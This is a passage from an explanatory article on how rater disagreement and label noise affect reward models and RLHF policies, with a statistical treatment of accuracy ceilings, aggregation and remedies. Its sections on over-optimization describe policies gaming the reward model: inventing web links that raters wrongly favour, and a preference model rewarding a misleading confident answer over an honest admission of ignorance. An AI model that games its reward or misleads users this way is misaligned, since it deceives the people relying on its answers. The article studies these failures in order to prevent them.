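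An accuracy ceiling for single labels is also a poor guide to how well a model can match a carefully considered answer key. On Anthropic's separate evaluation of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference model chose the better response 86% of the time. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same questions.

### Recent estimates of the ceiling

Some researchers still treat the agreement rate as the ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls the 71.4% agreement among its experts a practical upper bound. Because its model predicted 65.68% of choices correctly, the paper concludes that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous examples rather than the model's limits.

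That conclusion doesn't follow from 71.4% agreement, because the ceiling could be as high as 82.7%, which would leave the model 17 points below it. Three experts judged each pair and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, but this rate can't show whether the ceiling is high or low, because the formula for three raters gives about 57% in either case.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, went to the opposite end of the range. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, choosing one itinerary or neither, and agreed with each other 71.69% of the time. Qu and colleagues assumed that every expert finds the right answer with the same probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong answers at random. With K options, agreement is then

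A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

For three options, this gives r = 83.9%, which they call the human reliability ceiling. With two options, their formula reduces to the upper bound given above. Sparrow's raters agreed on 67% of choices among three responses, for which the formula gives about 81%, while the lower bound remains 67%.

As a check, Qu and colleagues used the model to predict how often all three experts would agree. The predicted and observed rates were both about 59%. With three options, this test has some power, but it can't establish that the noise is equal. Suppose experts are unanimous on 48% of pairs, split evenly between two answers on 39%, and choose at random among all three on 13%. Two experts would again agree about 72% of the time and all three about 59%, but the ceiling would be only 72%.

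Qu and colleagues' evaluator, which scores itineraries by a weighted set of criteria, matched the experts 60.29% of the time. They adjusted this for noise to 68.9%, or 82% of the human ceiling. The adjustment is probably too large, because they treated 60.29% as agreement with a single expert but measured it against the majority of three, which is less noisy.

A dataset with five labels per pair allows a better estimate. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared pairs of images from four text-to-image models on each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, so two designers picked at random would agree about 58% of the time.

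| Assumption | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is equally noisy | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| Pairs are either unanimous or evenly split | 21% | 27% | 53% |
| Actual votes | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |

The actual votes are much closer to equal noise. This is direct evidence that the upper bound can be the better approximation, though it comes from a single image dataset.

Zhu and colleagues calculated two ceilings. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of designers in the majority. They describe this as comparing one designer with the majority of the other four, but their calculation also counts that designer's own vote when determining the majority. The second, 76.7%, assumes that a model predicts every 5–0 and 4–1 pair correctly and guesses on the rest.

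Both methods mistake luck for agreement. If designers flipped coins, five votes would still come out 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5% of pairs, and each method would give a ceiling of 69%, although no model could beat 50%. (The paper lists 62.5% for random raters on the first measure, but the probabilities in its appendix give 68.75%.) Assuming that the designers are interchangeable, their votes imply the following figures:

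| Task | Expected or possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| A sixth designer predicts the majority of five | About 62% |
| A perfect model predicts one designer's choice | 63–69% |
| A perfect model predicts the majority of five | 70–81% |

Zhu and colleagues' best trained model predicted the majority on 61.1% of pairs. They place the model about 13 points below a single designer, but a new designer would probably do no better than the model. Their two ceilings fall within the range for a perfect model that predicts the majority, so there is room for improvement. They warn that any accuracy above 78% suggests an error, but that threshold is too low, because a perfect model might reach 81%.

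*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that if the exact share p of labelers who would choose one class is known for each item, averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest possible error, and so of the accuracy ceiling. With only a few votes per item, chance majorities make items look more predictable than they are, which biases the error estimate downward. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) finds that as votes are added, this bias can shrink much faster than earlier theory suggested, depending on how distinct the two classes are.

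The estimated accuracy ceiling can also be too low. The same paper gives an example in which an image classifier had a lower error than the supposed minimum.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and tests the model on the other, so that no vote is used twice. If a model exceeds the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the result is treated as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training or that the two calculations don't match, rather than as superhuman performance. Preference projects could use the same method, though it requires at least two labels per pair, and preferably many more.

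### How accurate reward models are now

Several recent papers test reward models on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices between responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and Wang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|
| Eight earlier open reward models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 59.2–64.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' two diffusion reward models, 8 billion | 62.5% and 63.0% |
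| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, with relabelled data | 79.8% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, because the prompts, responses and raters are all different. A model that scores 64% on one set of choices may be better than one that scores 72% on another.

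But a plateau in scores is easy to mistake for the ceiling set by label noise. In the table, eight open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, scored within five points of each other. An 8-billion-parameter model then scored 13 points higher than the best of them. The main change was in the training data. The Skywork team combined human checks with labelling by language models to select 26 million preference pairs. For the most accurate version, it also reversed the labels of pairs it had discarded and added them back.

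Zhu and colleagues had a similar but smaller surprise. Their model's accuracy stayed at around 58% when they changed its size and settings, and rose to 61.1% only when the model processed both images together instead of scoring each one separately.

The ceiling can't be lower than the accuracy a model has already achieved on new comparisons. If none of the benchmark's choices were in Skywork's training data, the ceiling for those choices is at least Skywork's accuracy of 79.8%. The people who made the choices would then have to agree at least about 68% of the time, because 0.798² + 0.202² is about 0.68. Their agreement rate could be well below 79.8%, so it is neither impossible nor suspicious for a reward model's accuracy to exceed the rate at which two people agree.

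The ceiling also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary and a public reward model on human votes, excluding ties. The proprietary model predicted 87.5% of votes on mathematics, 73.9% on coding and 74.2% on general prompts. The public model predicted 70.8%, 57.3% and 59.6%. Voters can often check which answer to a mathematics problem is right, so they probably agree more on mathematics. The 87.5% figure comes from only 120 votes and has a margin of error of about six points, but even the bottom of that range is well above that model's other two scores.

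The gap between the two models is 14 to 17 points in these three subjects. Noise in the votes can't explain it, because both models were scored on the same votes. At least on these prompts, the public model's errors came largely from the model itself.

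## Judging what disagreement does to the trained model

A reward model that predicts 72% of raters' choices may still push a policy in the right direction more than 72% of the time. If 84 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B and the reward model scores A higher, a policy trained on its scores will learn to write responses like A every time, even though 16 raters disagree. Disagreement damages the reward when the errors in the labels don't cancel out.

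### Random errors and the number of labels

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer A, and slips of attention flip each recorded label with probability e. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

This share is above one half whenever p is, as long as e is below one half. A's lead over an even split shrinks from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½), but with unlimited labels the reward model would still score A higher.

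With few labels, a smaller lead is harder to detect. Take e = 0.164, the error rate that would account for all the disagreement among InstructGPT's training raters if every pair were equally noisy. The lead shrinks to 67% of its original size. Chance variation in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so seeing the smaller lead equally clearly takes about

1 / (1 − 2e)² = 1 / 0.672² ≈ 2.2

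times as many labels. This is a rough rule. It works best for close pairs, and it understates the cost for pairs on which careful raters would all agree, because a single clean label would settle those.

If slips explain all the disagreement, (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, where e is each rater's error rate and A is the agreement rate between two raters. Compared with error-free labeling, a project then needs 2.2 times as many labels at 72.6% agreement, 5 times as many at 60% and 10 times as many at 55%. These figures are pessimistic, since some disagreement is a matter of taste. At the agreement rates of 2022, a project could make up for random errors by collecting more labels, but at rates close to 50% it could not afford enough of them.

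The same formula corrects a reward model's measured accuracy. If a model ranks a share t of pairs the way careful raters would, it will match a share e + (1 − 2e)t of the noisy labels. If e is 0.164, the 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models corresponds to ranking 83% of pairs correctly, and each further point of measured accuracy means about 1.5 points of real improvement.

Random flips do distort the sizes of the gaps between scores:

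| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Score gap without errors | Score gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 83% | 4.60 | 1.58 |

The largest gaps between scores shrink the most, so a response that almost everyone would reject loses fewer points than it should. Training may then favor small improvements elsewhere even when they bring too high a risk of a terrible response.

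### Evidence that noisy labels were good enough

Sparrow's raters had low agreement, but Glaese and colleagues argued that such labels can still be useful. They pointed to earlier projects, including InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, where raters often disagreed but their labels showed meaningful overall preferences and gave models enough signal to improve.

The InstructGPT results support this argument. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and the figure could not have exceeded 75% if they had been guessing half the time. However, GPT-3 was a weak baseline, and InstructGPT had also learned from responses that people had written. A stricter test compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from those written responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to this model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so the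 preference comparisons and reinforcement learning had added something that raters could recognise.

People with similar training and instructions judged the result, so this doesn't show that the raters were right. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides some evidence beyond their preferences. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3.

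OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project gives a more direct example of a reward model that was more reliable than its labels. Its raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped who did what in human-written summaries, their larger reward model preferred the original summary 97.2% of the time.

### Errors that raters share

Averaging helps only when errors point in different directions. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct but plain one. A single label will be wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three labels 78% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 95% of the time. Statisticians split the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

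error = bias² + variance / number of labels.

More labels reduce the second part and leave the first as it was.

The summarisation reward model had a bias of this kind, favouring longer summaries even though it reliably detected swapped roles. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with minimal edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The raters' own preferences may have contributed, but the model favoured length more than the human judges did.

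Anthropic's preference model favoured a misleading answer about US elections over an honest "I don't know". It may have learned from raters to reward confidence, or it may have misjudged an unfamiliar kind of text. Showing the raters both answers would help to tell which. If they also chose the misleading answer, more of their labels would make the problem worse. If they chose the honest one, the model would need more varied examples.

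The raters' preference for broken web links is clearer evidence of a shared error. If responses with broken links win 70% of comparisons against otherwise similar responses, the reward model will learn to add log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the score of any response with a link. The policy would then learn to invent links. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same people would only make the estimate of this bonus more precise.

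A rater who reads one dialogue can't notice faults that only appear across many, such as a tendency to guess in line with stereotypes. DeepMind tested Sparrow for this tendency on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. On questions where the right answer was that nobody could know, reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that the model always gives a stereotyped answer. Glaese and colleagues attributed much of the increase to Sparrow admitting ignorance less often. Raters could have caused this by preferring any answer to an admission of ignorance, but the test can't show whether they did.

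### Groups with opposed preferences

A reward model can learn the wrong preferences even when every rater has judged carefully. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This could be the rater's identity or the question the rater was answering, for example when a developer combines Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming labels without marking which is which.

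In a hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms the few who need it.

Suppose, for example, that leaving the grant out benefits 80% of users by 1 point each and harms the other 20% by 20 points each. On average, users lose 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the comparisons record only which response each user preferred, so the reward model learns an 80–20 preference for leaving the grant out. None of the labels is a mistake, and collecting more from the same users would give the same result.

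Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the usual training method does with such data. If labels are unlimited and cover all pairs of responses equally, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

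| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Response B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If nobody had sampled response C, A would have scored highest. Which responses raters see can therefore change which one the policy learns to write, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

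The proof also suggests why random flips do little harm in the long run. Flipping every label with the same probability changes every average by the same formula, so the responses stay in the same order.

Raters can gain from lying under this rule. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would win. Paid raters in 2022 had little reason to try this, but users who want to change a product might try it.

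In some cases, no set of scores can fit the preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this pattern to show a limit of reward models. A 2:1 preference calls for a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so A should score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. These gaps add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero because each response has only one score.

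A model that judges each pair separately could predict at most 67% of individual choices here. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can match the majority on only two of the three pairs. Its best accuracy is therefore (67 + 67 + 33) / 3, or 56%, which is below that ceiling.

A larger reward model doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the reward model's loss into loss from information the model discards and loss from conflicting preferences that scores cannot represent, such as a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A model that distinguishes more responses discards less information but has more of these circles to fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. It is unknown how common such circles were in the 2022 datasets. One person's ranking can't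 contain a circle, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each.

### When the policy exploits errors

Even an error that rarely matters in the training data can become important during reinforcement learning, because the policy searches for high-scoring responses. Its responses usually get better at first, but training for too long causes what researchers call over-optimization, where the scores keep rising while people like the responses less.

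Suppose a reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the score by 2.5 on average but true quality by only 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scores were perfect. Errors like these slow improvement without reversing it. Quality starts to fall when some poor responses have scores so inflated that a large enough search will select them.

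Stiennon and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained policies against an early reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters compared the resulting summaries with ones people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model tended to score higher the summaries that people liked less.

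Anthropic looked for the same problem without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two models. The models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The gap reveals errors that came from one half of the labels, but not habits that raters brought to both. Bai and colleagues warned that the two models might fail in the same way.

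To study label noise, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large reward model whose judgements they treated as correct. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, either leaving the labels unchanged or flipping 25% of them. They then compared using a single reward model with three ways of combining five: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the five disagreed.

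Combining five reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses improved the final quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimization, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average. The other two methods avoided this.

With reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent over-optimization, and the larger penalty noticeably reduced response quality.

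When the number of labels is fixed, random noise therefore does more than lower measured accuracy. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree about 25% of the time, but independent errors at a rate of only about 15% would produce that much disagreement, so 25% is a harsh test. By the rule above, a dataset with 25% of its labels flipped carries about as much information as a quarter as many clean labels, so some of the damage may be the same as that of a smaller dataset.

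Taking the lowest of the five models' scores also has a limit, because the models learned from identical labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They can disagree about errors that arise by chance in training, but if the labels consistently reward dead links, all five models will probably score dead links highly, and even the lowest score will be high.

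*AlpacaFarm* (2023) takes a similar approach but replaces the raters with language models and adds label noise to imitate human inconsistency. Over-optimization appeared with this simulated feedback, as it does with human feedback. Simulation is therefore a cheap way to study the problem, although randomly flipped labels can't reproduce the mistakes that people share.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the policy

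Developers often choose between reward models by their accuracy on a test set. This measure weights all mistakes equally, even though training pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

Suppose one response in 100 contains an invented link, and these are always the worst responses. A reward model that always ranks these first but ranks everything else perfectly will be wrong on only about 2% of random pairs. But if the developer generates 64 responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one, the user will get an invented link 47% of the time. With 500 responses, that rises to 99%. A model with 80% accuracy would be much safer if all its mistakes were between responses of similar quality.

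Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. With the usual penalty for drifting, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(response) × e^(r/β),

where π₀ is again its probability under the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.4. If A's score is 0.8 higher, the policy will write A 88% of the time. If another reward model ranks every pair the same way but has gaps a tenth as large, the policy will write A only 55% of the time. A developer could correct this by lowering β, but not if the gaps are too small on some prompts and too large on others.

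Accuracy can also change when the policy does. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary's, agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised models. On summaries from the policy they had trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Their reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of those comparisons.

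At Anthropic, the final preference model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the initial models, 70% when an earlier preference model had selected the responses, and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell largely because the responses were getting better, which made the choices harder. Bai and colleagues then trained two policies with equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons from the initial models and the other using an even mixture of all three kinds. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so selecting data by how easy the labels were to predict might have meant choosing the worse set.

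Test accuracy can still identify a reward model that has learned very little. To compare good reward models, a developer needs to measure accuracy on responses from the current policy and have people compare policies from several points in training. Bai and colleagues did this and found that their policy improved, but raters' preferences did not match the preference model's predictions.

### Choosing a remedy

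The best use of a labelling budget depends on the cause of the disagreement:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pairs with one label each | Labels and new responses | Random mistakes | Shared errors and opposed groups |
| Majority vote of several labels | Two or more extra labels per pair | Random mistakes | Shared errors; it also hides minority views |
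| Soft labels and ties | Little, if raters already give this information | Nearly equal responses and split opinions | The choice between groups |
| Separate scores for groups | Raters' identities and enough labels from each group | Differences in taste and values | Deciding which group to follow |
| Clearer prompts and instructions | Researchers' time | Ambiguity | Taste and shared errors |
| AI feedback | A smaller set of human labels to correct it | A shortage of labels | Errors that human raters share |
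| Expert checks | More time per label | Shared factual errors | Taste and values |

When labeling mistakes are random, money is usually better spent on labels for new pairs than on repeated labels. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, the information in a label is roughly proportional to the square of how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority label was therefore worth (0.77 − 0.5)² / (0.72 − 0.5)², or about 1.5 single labels, but cost as much as three. By this measure, a majority of three independent labels can never be worth more than 2.25 single ones. The project usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible.

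New pairs have less of an advantage over repeated labels when the pairs are expensive to produce, as when raters have to write long conversations or provoke harmful ones. New pairs also have diminishing returns. In the summarisation project, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Repeated labels are still worth collecting for a sample of pairs, because they show why raters disagree and make a cleaner test set.

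When a project does have several labels for a pair, it can keep the split instead of the majority. If a share s of raters chose A, and d is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

loss = −s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d).

Training on this "soft label" is mathematically the same as training on every vote separately and averaging the losses. Training on the majority label would instead treat a 7–3 split as unanimous and keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores.

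Raters can mark a tie, or mark every option as bad, at almost no extra cost. A tie provides a soft label even when there is only one rater. OpenAI and Anthropic left such close calls out of their training data, but DeepMind let raters mark ties in some of its data collection and trained the reward model to give tied responses equal probabilities. If a rater marked every option as bad, DeepMind added an imaginary response with an average score, so the model learned to score the real ones below it.

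Soft labels record that groups disagree, but the reward model still gives each response a single score. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that could follow the preferences of a particular group, which would require enough labels from each group. If a group labelled 5% of InstructGPT's comparison data, its reward model would have only about 1,700 prompts to train on. Somebody would also have to decide which group's preferences to use when a response affects everyone.

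Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing who the raters were. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people's choices depend on something the data doesn't record. They trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together without marking which was which, and it predicted wide ranges where the two goals conflicted. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, exploit this conflict. When the researchers penalised responses with wide ranges, the reward model gave harmful answers to such prompts the higher score much less often.

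Language models can label far more comparisons than people can, but they have biases of their own, such as a liking for long answers. More AI labels reduce the random variation and leave those biases in place. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a large number of AI labels with a few human ones. In the simplest case, with unlimited AI labels, the share of the AI's bias that their method should remove at each training step is

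a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels in the batch, and S is the variation in the human labels' effect that the AI labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best share is 9% with 10 human labels, 50% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. When human labels are scarce, correcting the bias fully would add more random error than it removed.

In experiments with few human labels, this method worked better than earlier ways of combining the two sources. The largest experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters. But the method treats human labels as correct, so it would preserve a human preference for dead links.

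Correcting errors that raters share requires giving them better information, and sometimes changing the task. The web passages beside Sparrow's answers let raters check claims without doing their own research. DeepMind also used three-way comparisons in its main evaluation because it worried that raters choosing between two responses would decide based only on which one had evidence, without reading carefully. Asking specific questions about rules can also draw raters' attention to faults they would otherwise overlook.

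A project can find out whether an error is widespread by having an expert check a sample of the dataset. If an expert checked 200 independent comparisons in which exactly one response had a dead link, the project could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often its raters preferred that response. It could then correct those labels or lower the reward for responses with dead links.
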